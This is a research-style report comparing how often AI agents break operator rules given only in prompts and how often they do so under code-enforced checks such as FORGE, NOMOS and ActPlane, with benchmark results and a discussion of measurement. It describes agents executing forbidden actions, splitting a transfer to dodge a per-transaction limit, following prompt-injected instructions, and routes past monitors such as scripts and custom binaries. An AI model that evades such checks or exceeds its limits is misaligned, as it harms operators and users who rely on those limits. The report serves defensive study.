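# Violation rates of AI agents under prompted and code-enforced rules: evidence, test design and the meaning of zero

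## Rules in the prompt and rules in code

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to query a database, send an email, run a command or move money. Operators usually want to limit what an agent does. They can write a rule into the model's instructions (a prompted constraint), which the model may or may not follow. Or they can have a program outside the model check each action and block any that breaks the rule before it runs (a code-enforced constraint). Researchers and software companies have measured, mostly in 2026, how often agents break rules under these arrangements, and many of the measurements come from people who built the enforcement program they were testing. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an open-source enforcement program, comes with the claim that rules in prompts had a 26.67% violation rate in testing and the toolkit's own enforcement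 0.00%. This report examines how far the evidence supports such a contrast and what a zero means.

### From a request to a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes how this works under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, client software sends them to a server as a request, known as a tool call, and the server runs it. The protocol has no built-in step between the model's choice and the server's execution in which a program checks whether this agent may make this call with these arguments.

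Here, a policy is the set of rules that determines which actions an agent may take and under what conditions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) lists several other uses of the word. Security engineers use it to mean formal access rules, application developers use it to mean constraints on an agent's workflow, and in reinforcement learning it can mean the trained model itself.

Suppose an agent pays bills for a small company. Its transfer tool takes a recipient and an amount, and the company's policy has one rule, that no transfer may exceed $500. The owner writes, "Please pay the bills in the March folder." The folder holds an internet bill for $120 and a plumber's invoice for $900. In a good outcome, the agent pays the internet bill and tells the owner that the invoice is over the limit. The $500 rule comes from PolicyGym, a set of test cases that Shang, Du and colleagues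 built to train and test guards (*AgentPolicyForge*, 2026).

### The same request under four arrangements

With no rule in the prompt or the code, the model receives the owner's message, the list of tools and the two bills. It proposes both transfers, and the tool executes them. If there is a mistake here, it is the company's, because it left its limit in a document that neither the model nor the tool can read. The tool checks only that the recipient exists and that the amount is a number. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call such a tool policy-permissive because it executes any well-formed call, even one that policy forbids. Their example is an airline tool that confirms that a reservation exists and then cancels it, regardless of the fare rules. A transfer tool with the $500 limit built in would return an error for any transfer above the limit, so a separate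 check would add little.

Putting the rule in the prompt adds one sentence to what the model receives. The model can then compare 900 with 500, and usually will, but nothing forces it to. It can lose track of the rule late in a long conversation, accept the owner's assurance that this invoice is an exception, or follow a line that a fraudster has planted in the invoice (an attack known as prompt injection). It can also be too cautious and refuse a payment of $480. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement: an instruction is a good way to guide a model's plans, but it carries no guarantee. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden." The operator may also not find out when the model makes a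 mistake. In the airline tests that Reddy and colleagues ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, the policy was in the model's instructions, yet 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool error.

A model-based guard is a second language model that judges each call the agent proposes. Shang and colleagues give their guard the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, the tool's description and any state visible before the action. It does not get the outcome, since the call has not run yet. For the plumber's invoice, the guard reads the rule, finds 900 in the call and should answer "block". This approach is attractive because the policy can stay in ordinary prose. A model can try to apply a rule such as "query any payment that looks unusual for this supplier", whereas a programmer would first have to define "unusual".

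But the guard also makes errors. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, turned companies' design documents into guards that classified an application's inputs and outputs as acceptable or unacceptable. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the guards were right on 68 to 73% of cases, tested on 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each of two applications. Those guards classified text rather than tool calls, and newer models should do better, so these results don't show how accurate a payment guard would be today. A guard can also share the agent's weaknesses. In the tests by Shang and colleagues, the agent and the guard both read the attacker's request, so one persuasive story could mislead both. Their evaluation also let a call through if the guard's answer was garbled.

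A code check replaces the second model with a fixed program. Reddy and colleagues call their version a gate, a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database and returns "allow" or "reject". The $500 rule needs one line of code, which rejects the call if the tool is "transfer" and the amount is above 500. The program never receives the owner's assurances or the text of the invoice, so neither can affect its decision. It always returns the same answer for the same call and database state. A rejected transfer does not run. The agent receives the reason instead of a result and can change its plan, ideally by telling the owner about the limit.

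A program enforces the rule as coded, which may differ from the policy that someone meant to write. Suppose the company also pays suppliers abroad and the amount argument carries no currency. The check then blocks a transfer of 40,000 yen, worth well under $500, and passes one of 450 pounds, worth more than $500. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes stranger errors that arose when a language model translated written policies into checks. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a check that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two look-up tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past it. A person reading that clause would assume an exception for those two tools, but a program applies only the exceptions written into it. Another candidate check would have required the customer's approval before the agent looked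 up a flight's status. Yu and colleagues added a verification step to catch such defects before the checks went live.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the check crashes. Reddy and colleagues built their gates to let the call proceed, so that a bug in a gate cannot stop legitimate work. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend default-deny, under which no call runs unless a rule allows it. The check also has to cover every route to the bank, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation.

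### How a permitted tool breaks a rule

The company could prevent overpayments by removing the transfer tool, but the agent could then no longer pay bills. Most policies worth testing are about using a permitted tool wrongly. Shang and colleagues formally define a call as breaking policy if its tool is off the permitted list, if it touches a resource outside the permitted set, or if a condition on its arguments and the current state applies but is not met. Every violating case in their test set uses a permitted tool, so a guard that only recognised forbidden tools would catch none of them.

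The $900 invoice is a violation because of an argument. A $200 transfer out of another customer's account would be a violation because of the resource, even though the amount is allowed. Violations that depend on state are the least visible. For example, one of the illustrative rules that Shang and colleagues list bans transfers between 21:00 and 05:00 UTC. Under this rule, the $120 internet payment is allowed at 12:00 and forbidden at 22:00, although the call is identical.

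Sometimes an agent cannot see the fact that determines whether an action breaks a rule. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", is a headcount-planning document that only HR staff and managers may see, but neither its name nor anything the tools return reveals this. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each carried out the violating action in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. A more careful prompt would help little here, because the model lacks the facts it needs to follow it. Code that lacks those facts has the same problem. A filter that looked only at content classified 68.8% of the recorded runs correctly, compared with 93.0% for a checker that could consult a map of the organisation's people, documents and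 permissions. Wu and Gong built both the checker and the test, and they describe the conditions as favourable to the checker.

Several permitted calls can also add up to something that the policy forbids. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open-weight models a transfer tool and a limit of $1,000 per transaction. When asked to transfer $2,000, one agent announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice. This violated the policy, which explicitly banned splitting, but a check on each transfer's amount would have allowed both. Two payments of $450 to the plumber would not break the $500 rule as written. If the company wants to prevent such payments, it needs a rule about totals and a check that takes earlier transfers into account.

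### Counting violations

A run is one pass through a request from start to finish. An attempted violation is a rule-breaking action that the agent proposes, whether or not anything blocks it. An executed violation is one that takes effect. The violation rate is the number of executed violations divided by a stated denominator. Two other measures show how much the protection interferes with legitimate work. The over-block rate is the share of legitimate runs in which the agent refuses a permitted action or an enforcer blocks it. Task success is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's legitimate task.

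Suppose the company tests its agent on 100 requests that invite a violation, each with at least one bill over $500, and on 100 legitimate requests where every bill is within the limit. It tries four configurations, or arms. The guard and code arms also keep the rule in the prompt. All the numbers are invented.

| Arm | Inviting runs with an attempted violation | Inviting runs with an executed violation | Legitimate runs with a permitted transfer refused or blocked | Legitimate runs completed |
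|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 98 | 98 | 0 | 96 |
| Prompt only | 20 | 20 | 6 | 90 |
| Prompt plus guard | 20 | 5 | 10 | 86 |
| Prompt plus code | 20 | 0 | 8 | 88 |

There are 100 requests of each sort, so the counts are also percentages. The violation rate per inviting run is 98% with no rule, 20% with the prompt, 5% with the guard and 0% with code. The attempt rate is 20% in all three arms that have the rule, because the guard and the code check change what happens to a proposal, not what the agent proposes. Real agents may react to a rejection, for instance by retrying, which would also change the attempt rate. The over-block rate is 6% for the prompt alone, since the agent turns down six payments it could have made. The guard wrongly blocks four more runs and the code check two, both in yen. Task success is lower than the over-block rate alone would suggest, because in every arm the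 agent also pays the wrong account in four runs.

The rates of attempted and executed violations can differ for reasons other than blocking. Yu, Carroll and Bentley report that, on prompts that required some arithmetic before the payment, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases and executed one in 41%. The 82% comes from a version of the test that blocked violations and the 41% from a version that let them through, so the gap cannot measure how much harm the blocking prevented, although Yu and colleagues interpret it that way.

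The choice of denominator can change a violation rate several-fold even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the 100 inviting requests in the prompt-only arm are 20 different tasks, each run five times. In the 20 violating runs, the agent made 30 transfers over the limit. It made 120 transfers across all 100 inviting runs, or 600 tool calls counting look-ups. The violating runs came from eight of the 20 tasks, and the legitimate requests produced no violations.

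| Denominator | Calculation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tool calls in inviting runs | 30 of 600 | 5% |
| Transfers in inviting runs | 30 of 120 | 25% |
| Inviting runs | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| All runs, legitimate ones included | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Tasks with at least one violating run | 8 of 20 | 40% |

All five figures are correct. Counting look-ups lowers the violation rate, as does adding requests that gave the agent no occasion to break a rule. Counting by task raises it, because a task counts as a violation even if only one of its five runs breaks a rule. The false-alarm rate also depends on the unit counted. If a guard wrongly blocks 5% of permitted calls and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 54% of legitimate runs that are fifteen calls long (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

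When violations are measured per executed action, enforcement also changes the denominator. In the airline tests of the NOMOS gate, Yu and colleagues found that 234 of the undefended agent's 353 state-changing calls (66.3%) broke the rules they were checking. With the gate on, 3 of 116 did (2.6%). The rate per call fell 26-fold, but the number of violations fell 78-fold, from 0.94 to 0.01 per simulated conversation. The gate refused 226 attempts, which never executed and so count in neither the numerator nor the denominator. In their retail tests, the number of calls hardly changed (611 without the gate, 582 with it), so the two ways of counting give nearly the same reduction.

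Task success also needs a similar check, because a run can complete the task and still break a rule. Without the gate, 52 of the 239 retail runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained a violation. Yu and colleagues therefore also report safe completion, the share of runs that complete the task with no violation. In retail without the gate, safe completion was 41.0%, compared with a task success rate of 52.4%.

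## What code enforcement guarantees, and on what conditions

In the invented payment test, the arm with a code check had no executed violations. The designer of an enforcement program can sometimes prove before any test that there will be no such violations, if certain conditions hold. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions for their enforcement program FORGE (called PCAS in its first version) in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*.

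### How FORGE reaches a verdict

FORGE runs alongside an existing agent and does not change how the agent plans or reasons. Its code runs when the model produces a message, before a tool runs and before other code sends a web request. At these points it records what happens and holds back each proposed action until it has checked the action against the policy.

The record is an event graph in which every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow leads from each event to any later event that may depend on it. A model's output could reflect anything in its input, so FORGE draws an arrow to each new message from every message in that input. When several agents work at once, a chronological log would be simpler but wouldn't show which events influenced which.

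When the agent proposes an action, FORGE waits until the graph includes everything that led up to it and then assembles a set of facts. Some describe the action, such as its tool and recipient. Others identify the person or agent behind it, whose credentials FORGE has checked. The rest come from the graph, where FORGE follows the arrows backwards from the action and collects every event that may have influenced it.

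The policy is a list of rules in Datalog, a logic language in which each rule gives a conclusion and the conditions under which it follows. Evaluating a Datalog policy always finishes, which matters because the agent has to wait for the answer. If any rule yields "deny", FORGE blocks the action and sends the agent the reason, even if another rule yields "allow" (this is called deny-overrides). If the rules yield only "allow", the action runs, and if they yield neither, a preset default applies.

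Suppose an agent has read an outside vendor's document and a sensitive internal file, and now proposes an email to an outside address. The prose policy forbids sending information to an external recipient if untrusted input influenced the message and the message carries sensitive data. The Datalog rule uses the same three conditions, denying any action that sends something outside, is tainted and has a secret. Supporting rules define the last two terms. The vendor's document is tainted because its source is untrusted, and any event that depends on a tainted event is tainted too. The "secret" label spreads from the internal file in the same way. FORGE traces the email's dependencies back to both documents. Because all three conditions hold, it blocks the email. The same email to a colleague would not trigger this rule, because the first condition fails.

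These labels track what the model has read, not what it has written. If the agent tried to email the vendor only "Thank you, received", the email would still get both labels and FORGE would block it, although it discloses nothing. So even in this textbook example, the encoded rule is stricter than the sentence it came from.

### Why the zero follows by logic

Palumbo and colleagues state the guarantee that "if the policy derives a denial for a candidate action, that action never executes." It depends on two conditions. Complete mediation means that the monitor intercepts every action relevant to the policy before it has an effect outside the system. Faithful observation means that the facts given to the policy correctly describe the events, dependencies, actions and identities its rules refer to.

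The proof is short. Suppose that an action ran although the encoded policy, applied to the true facts, denies it. By complete mediation, the monitor had the action before it took effect. By faithful observation, the monitor worked from the true facts, so it derived a denial, and a derived denial always blocks. The action therefore did not run, which contradicts the starting assumption. (The argument also takes for granted that the monitor and the Datalog engine have no bugs.)

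This proof does not depend on the model, the prompt or the number of runs. It applies equally to a careful agent and to one that tries to break the rules on every turn: neither executes any violations of the encoded policy. The abstract of the first version reports "zero policy violations in instrumented runs" of customer-service tasks. If "violations" means breaches of the encoded policy and both conditions held, zero was guaranteed, and more runs would not have made it more certain. A test can still reveal that one of the conditions fails or that the program has a bug. It can also measure what the proof does not cover, such as whether agents still finish their tasks after a block.

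*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) makes a similar argument for the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking tool calls against a signed list of an agent's permissions. Uchibeke founded the company that develops and operates the reference implementation. If the agent's software calls the check, a tool call cannot run unless the check returns "allow". Uchibeke calls this result "a proposition conditioned on platform trust, not a theorem" because it cannot be proved from the algorithm alone that the software calls the check.

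Even under ideal conditions, a gate cannot enforce every kind of policy. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, takes the facts as given and finds that a deterministic gate can enforce only safety policies, in which a violation happens at a definite point and cannot be undone later. The gate also needs enough memory to distinguish histories that contain a violation from those that don't. For example, it can limit each transfer without any memory, but it needs a running sum to limit the day's total. The version of the Open Agent Passport that Uchibeke describes keeps no such sum, though a draft of the next version adds one.

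Duties to act fall outside this class. A gate can stop a wrong refund, but it can't make an agent answer a customer within two days. Sometimes a policy writer can turn a duty into a condition on a later action. In a demonstration with a coding agent, Palumbo and colleagues wanted every change to go through security scans, so their policy blocks publishing code until a passing scan has followed each edit. The event graph is useful here because a scan run before the edit doesn't count.

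### Actions on channels that nobody monitors

FORGE covers the tool-calling layers of several agent frameworks and two common libraries for web requests. It does not intercept raw network connections opened by the agent's code, so its guarantee does not extend to them. The guarantee also does not cover text the agent writes. In tests with injected instructions, some agents recommended an attacker's hotel in their final answer to the user, and the monitor could not block this because it involved no tool call.

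Coding agents can bypass a check on their tool calls even when no attacker is involved. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, give the example of an agent that writes a script containing a command to commit code and runs the script later. The check examines only the request to run the script, so it misses the commit. Their program, also called ActPlane, moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor every program the agent starts, directly or through other programs. An operator can then require that a test command has succeeded before any "git commit" runs. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still avoid a rule that matches the command's name by using its own custom program in place of Git, although that program's file and network operations would remain visible.

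Checks at a lower level miss fewer actions but have less information about what an action means. Uchibeke describes an agent that is limited to $100 per payment but makes a $500 charge through an approved payment service. A sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses an agent can reach, allows the charge because the service's address is permitted. To stop it, a program has to compare the amount with the limit, and both are available at the tool call.

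### Wrong and missing facts

A monitor that intercepts every action can still work from bad information. FORGE can miss dependencies if one monitored function starts several tasks at once and those tasks send messages that no other monitoring point records. The check may then run on an incomplete graph and allow an email that it would have blocked with a complete one. If nobody has marked a file as sensitive, the secrecy rule never applies to it. Wu and Gong's headcount document presents the same problem, because no tool revealed its status.

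Palumbo and colleagues treat surplus arrows in the graph as the safe kind of error, since they lead to more blocking. That is true of rules that deny an action because of something in its history. But when a rule requires an approval in the history, a surplus arrow could let an action through by connecting it to an approval given for a different purpose. The hand-written airline policy for FORGE has a related weakness. It requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a reservation, but a confirmation anywhere in the conversation counts, even one about a different reservation.

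Some facts depend on what a customer or a tool reports. The airline policy lets customers with travel insurance cancel for health reasons, and the program takes the reason from what the customer writes. It can establish only that the customer claimed to be ill, so a customer who lies gets the cancellation. A human clerk would have the same difficulty. Even with "faithful observation", a fact can be accurate as a record of the conversation but false about the world. The coding policy likewise relies on its security scanners, and if a scanner misses a flaw, the policy treats the flawed code as clean.

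The guarantee is weakest where a language model supplies the fact that a rule depends on. Palumbo and colleagues applied FORGE to OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people over different messaging channels. They split it into separate agents for Alex's private life, the manager, the project team and clients. When the manager's agent asks the private one when Alex is free, the first draft of the reply mentions doctor's appointments, a dinner with parents and stress about a failed client pitch. A rule forbids replies that give reasons for Alex's absence, and a second model decides whether a reply does so. It flags this draft, FORGE blocks it, and the next draft gives only days and times. The block is deterministic once the second model flags a reply, but a cleverly worded reply could get past that model and leak private information even if the monitor works as designed. Palumbo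 and colleagues call this enforcement "inherently probabilistic" and leave its error rate under attack as an open problem. Another rule in the same system avoids this weakness by blocking project data from reaching a client unless the graph contains a vice-president's recorded approval, which the agent can't create by rephrasing its message.

### Clauses lost between prose and code

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them before a program can enforce them. Language models can do much of this work, but not reliably. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports that models may fail to formalise part of a statement, and that ambiguous language may have no single formal meaning. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) adds that a small rule language may be unable to express some conditions, such as those about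 time. The FORGE guarantee applies only after this step, so it does not cover such errors.

Palumbo and colleagues check a translation for coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the prose has at least one formal rule representing it. Faithfulness means that the requirement a rule cites justifies that rule. To check coverage, their translation program splits the policy into numbered requirements, labels every rule with its source requirement, and looks for requirements without rules and rules without requirements. To check faithfulness, a model receives a rule without the original text and describes in plain words what the rule does, and the program compares this description with the requirement. Withholding the original text keeps the model from reading the intended meaning into a faulty rule.

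The program also tests the rules on recorded conversations. For every action the agent proposed, the program asks a language model to judge, from the prose policy, whether the action was permitted. It then revises the rules until they match the model's judgment or someone establishes that the judgment was wrong.

Each of five airline policies produced in this way was tested in fifteen simulated conversations, on three tasks not used in the translation. The benchmark scored 67 of the 75 conversations as successes, with individual policies ranging from 10 of 15 to 15 of 15. The hand-written policy succeeded in all fifteen. Seven of the eight failures were on one task, in which FORGE wrongly blocked a cancellation, mainly because the faulty translations required an accepted reason for every cancellation. The airline allows a cancellation on any of several grounds, such as a business-class ticket,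 a booking made in the last 24 hours, or insurance together with an accepted reason.

Palumbo and colleagues explain why all the checks missed this mistake. The recorded conversations contained three proposed cancellations, and the judge had marked all three as violations, so a rule banning every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdicts. The judge and the translator also used the same model, so if it misread a clause the same way in both roles, the comparison would show no disagreement.

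The failures whose cause is known came from rules that were too strict. Such rules are easier to find than loose ones because they turn away legitimate customers. When a rule is too loose, a forbidden action goes through, the customer is satisfied, and the benchmark may still record a success. The result shows that a translated policy can pass every check and still be wrong, but three tasks are too few to estimate an error rate for translated policies in general.

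### Rules that never reached the code

A translation of a policy into code can be correct clause by clause and still omit a rule, as happened in FORGE's customer-service tests. The airline and retail policies both tell the agent to make no more than one tool call at a time. The prompt included this rule both with and without FORGE, but Palumbo and colleagues did not encode it. Without FORGE, agents in the airline tests broke the rule in 34.5% of the turns in which they called tools, compared with 34.0% with FORGE. In retail, the figures were 20.6% and 20.4%. Enforcing dozens of other rules made practically no difference to how often agents broke this one. If FORGE's violation count covers only the encoded rules, a run with several of these breaches can still count as having no violations.

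Sometimes the missing rule is specific to one user's request. In a travel test, a user asked for the best-rated hotel under a certain price, and the agent received an injected instruction to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. FORGE allowed the booking because the hotel was in the trusted catalogue, the dates matched the request, and the policy had no rule that compared the hotel's price with the user's limit. This happened in only a few runs, but enforcing the existing rules more carefully would not have prevented it.

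A default-allow policy permits any action that no rule covers, which could include harmful ones, while a default-deny policy blocks it, and the operator will probably hear about the omission from a user. The default-deny policy that Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend therefore gives some protection against actions that nobody thought of. It would not have helped with the hotel, because a travel agent must be able to book hotels and the policy must contain a rule that allows it.

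### Rules too vague to encode

Baracaldo classifies every policy by how precisely it is defined, from strict to fuzzy, and by how it is enforced, from soft to hard. Hard enforcement is deterministic, while soft enforcement depends on a model's behaviour. She advises using hard enforcement for strict policies and soft enforcement for fuzzy ones. A strict policy, such as a rule about who may access a database, should not be left to a prompt, because a better mechanism exists. A fuzzy policy such as "prevent sycophancy" can only have soft enforcement, because researchers are still working out what sycophancy is and nobody has a deterministic test for it. She also describes a middle case, in which a system breaks a complicated instruction into small steps, verifies the model's work on each and redoes it where necessary.

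This is an argument from a survey of existing systems and Baracaldo doesn't measure how many real policies fall where. Two other studies give some idea. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 policies in them. They classed 17% as purely a matter of meaning or style, for example "always explain your reasoning before changes", and 83% as rules whose violation would be visible in files, commands or network traffic. But only 26.4% of the visible ones contained everything needed to write a check. "Run the full test suite before committing" is clear to a programmer, yet no program can enforce it until someone names the command that runs the tests. Multiplying the two shares, about 22% of all the policies were ready to encode as they stood. (Language models did the labelling, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements.)

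*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives a much higher figure, classifying 74% of the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks as enforceable by fixed checks. It looks only at security and safety, in policies for agents with a narrow job, and most of the checks were simple, such as validating an argument or requiring a confirmation. The paper cautions that its benchmark policies may not reflect commercial practice and that the classification depended on its authors' judgement.

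The coding rules suggest that a rule's strictness depends partly on how much work someone has put into it. ActPlane gives this work to the agent, which reads the project, finds the test command and writes the check. According to Zheng and colleagues, rules loaded before the agent starts carry a guarantee because the agent cannot alter them. Rules that the agent writes for itself while working only help it comply, because an agent under an attacker's control could write useless ones, though it could not weaken the rules loaded earlier.

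Under Baracaldo's advice, a rule such as "be fair to customers" belongs with soft enforcement because it is fuzzy. An airline could still extract some strict rules from it, such as giving customers in the same position the same compensation. FORGE's airline policy partly does this. It sets compensation for eligible customers at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delay, and an agent cannot pay more to someone who argues harder. In this respect, code may well be fairer than a clerk who gives in to persistent customers.

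The same policy also forbids compensation unless the customer asks for it. Suppose two passengers on the same cancelled flight are both eligible. One knows to request compensation and gets $100. The other says only that her day is ruined, and FORGE blocks the agent if it tries to offer her anything. FORGE has enforced the rule perfectly, but many people would call the outcome unfair. The airline could drop that condition, but it would then face other questions, such as whether frequent flyers should qualify when others do not. Each answer gives FORGE another precise rule to enforce, but people can still disagree about whether that rule is fair.

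Much of what customers mean by fairness also involves no tool call. An agent can be patient with one person and curt with another, or mention a cheaper option to only one of them. The airline could have a second model judge every reply, as in the OpenClaw example, and block those it finds unfair. Code would then enforce the second model's judgement, but that judgement would be no more reliable than before. The violation rate would also be hard to measure, because "be fair to customers" doesn't specify what counts as a violation.

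## Experiments that run the same tasks with and without enforcement

Researchers can measure the effect of an enforcement program by running an agent on the same tasks with and without it. Most of these experiments use everyday requests, such as changing a flight, and nobody is trying to attack the agent. Agents still break rules, for example because they misread the policy or give in to an insistent customer.

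Several of these experiments use τ²-Bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a set of tools and a written policy. The benchmark scores a run mainly by comparing the final database with the one a correct solution would leave. Its airline tools allow actions that the policy forbids. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the policy document states twice that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules.

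### FORGE on airline and retail tasks

Palumbo and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks and all 114 retail tasks four times each, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the agent. They left out the benchmark's telecom tasks because the best agent on the public leaderboard passes more than 98% of them. This makes 164 × 4 × 3 = 1,968 runs in each arm. The paper's main text gives this figure as the number of trials per model, but the appendix gives it as the number per arm, and only the appendix is consistent with the other counts.

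Agents in both arms had the written policy in their prompt, so the experiment measures what FORGE adds to a prompt. No arm tested code enforcement without the written policy. The main outcome is task success. Averaged over the three models, it was 74.7% without FORGE and 81.5% with it on airline tasks, and 86.3% without and 87.4% with it on retail tasks.

| Domain | Model | Tasks with at least one blocked action | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
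|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 of 50 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 19 of 50 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Airline | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 of 50 | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 114 | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 40 of 114 | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Retail | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 15 of 114 | 87.5% | 87.3% |

GPT-5.2 attempted the most forbidden actions and gained the most from FORGE. Gemini rarely attempted one in the airline tests, so FORGE had little to prevent, and the drop of 1.5 points is probably noise. Across the three models, FORGE blocked something in 33 of the 150 pairs of airline task and model. Success on those 33 rose from 38.6% without FORGE to 69.7% with it. Success on the other 117 was 84.8% with and without FORGE, so the whole airline gain came from the pairs where FORGE intervened.

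Agents also became more consistent. The estimated chance that an agent completes a task in all four of its runs rose from 58.0% to 67.3% for airline tasks and from 71.9% to 74.6% for retail tasks. The checks added little expense or time to airline runs, whose mean cost rose from 25.7 to 26.6 US cents and mean duration from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds.

None of these figures is a violation rate, but the blocked calls allow a rough estimate of how often agents would have broken the encoded rules with only the prompt. FORGE blocked 93 calls in 68 of the 600 airline runs (11.3%) and 153 calls in 131 of the 1,368 retail runs (9.6%). If the agents without FORGE attempted violations equally often, about one in ten of their runs contained a violation that took effect. Some of the blocked calls were serious breaches, such as 42 cancellations that the airline's rules did not allow. Others were closer to clerical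 slips, such as 20 retail calls that listed an item for exchange although the customer was keeping it. Encoding a different set of rules would have given a different rate for the same behaviour.

The benchmark's scoring also misses some violations. Palumbo and colleagues searched the retail runs without FORGE for breaches of two rules that the benchmark does not score. In 17 runs the agent looked up products before it had verified the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs got full marks. Agents also changed a delivery address 11 times after changing the items in the order, which the policy forbids, and nine times the run still got full marks. A program that correctly enforces the second rule can turn a benchmark success into a failure, so changes in task success can understate how much enforcement improves compliance.

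### The earlier claim of 48% to 93%

The abstract of the first version of the paper by Palumbo and colleagues reported much more striking results. Compliance with the policy rose from 48% to 93%, and the runs with enforcement had no violations. Compliance must therefore measure more than the absence of violations, or those runs would have scored 100%. The other 7% were most likely runs in which the agent obeyed the rules but did not finish the task.

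The current version distinguishes a policy violation, defined as an executed action that breaches the policy, from a reasoning error, defined as a mistake that can stop an agent from finishing even though it breaks no rule. For the customer-service tests, it reports task success on the full set of airline and retail tasks, and its summary of the main results no longer includes the 48% and 93% figures. Among the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview replaces Gemini 3 Pro.

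The reported gains are now 6.8 and 1.1 points, down from 45. The old and new figures measure different things, so the drop doesn't mean that FORGE became less effective. The old figures also don't show a fall in the violation rate from 52% to 7%, because the same abstract reports zero violations under enforcement.

### When blocking raises task success

In the airline tests, agents succeed more often when a program blocks forbidden actions. Reddy and colleagues explain that a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run has already failed. If a gate rejects the cancellation, the database stays intact and the agent can still find a permitted solution.

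Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline domain. One checks whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation, and another checks whether a baggage change respects the allowance. A third rejects any change to the number of passengers, and the last requires the agent to read a record before writing to it. With GPT-4o-mini and five runs per task, the gates raised success from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%). A repetition with new random seeds and fifteen runs per task gave almost the same result, 30.8% without the gates and 43.1% with them, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain on these 50 tasks. The gates were not tested on held-out tasks, where the results may differ.

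As with FORGE, most of the gain came from tasks on which a gate had rejected something. Success on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, which accounts for 25 of the 31 additional successes. Success on the other 24 tasks rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

The gates clearly helped on a task in which the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. In the tests with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, agents with the gates solved this task in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them solved it at most once in 16. On another task, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection from a gate and did not complete the task in any of five runs. The gate prevented the violation each time, but the customer got no help.

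Reddy and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They call this result suggestive because they did not repeat it and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. But it agrees fairly well with the rise from 63.0% to 77.5% that Palumbo and colleagues found for the same model on the same 50 tasks, even though the two teams wrote their rules separately and used different models as the customer. Yu and colleagues also found that airline success rose with their NOMOS gate, but the rise was statistically significant only for the chance of succeeding in two, three or four runs in a row, not for a single run.

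If gates help by stopping silent violations, they should do little where the tools already block forbidden actions. Reddy and colleagues tested this with two negative controls, settings where they expected no benefit. The first was the retail domain, whose tools enforce many of their own rules. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 40 of 64 runs without gates to 37 of 64 with them. Chance could explain the drop, although a bug in a gate also blocked some corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. The second control was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use. The gate rejected nothing in its 200 entries, and success was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it. That difference gives an idea of how much results vary when the gate does nothing.

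The other two studies also found little change in retail. FORGE gained 1.1 points, and Yu and colleagues report slightly negative estimates, none of them significant. Based on transcripts, they attribute the losses to the order in which agents make changes. They say an agent that modifies an order's items first can't update the address afterwards, with or without the gate. In Palumbo and colleagues' runs without FORGE, however, the tool accepted such late address changes. If the tool also did so in the NOMOS tests, the gate may have caused some of the losses by enforcing the rule correctly.

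The measured benefit depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues picked because they had many of the relevant violations, the same gates raised success by 30.0 points instead of 12.4. A vendor could run an honest experiment on such tasks and report more than twice the benefit that a customer with an ordinary mix of requests would see.

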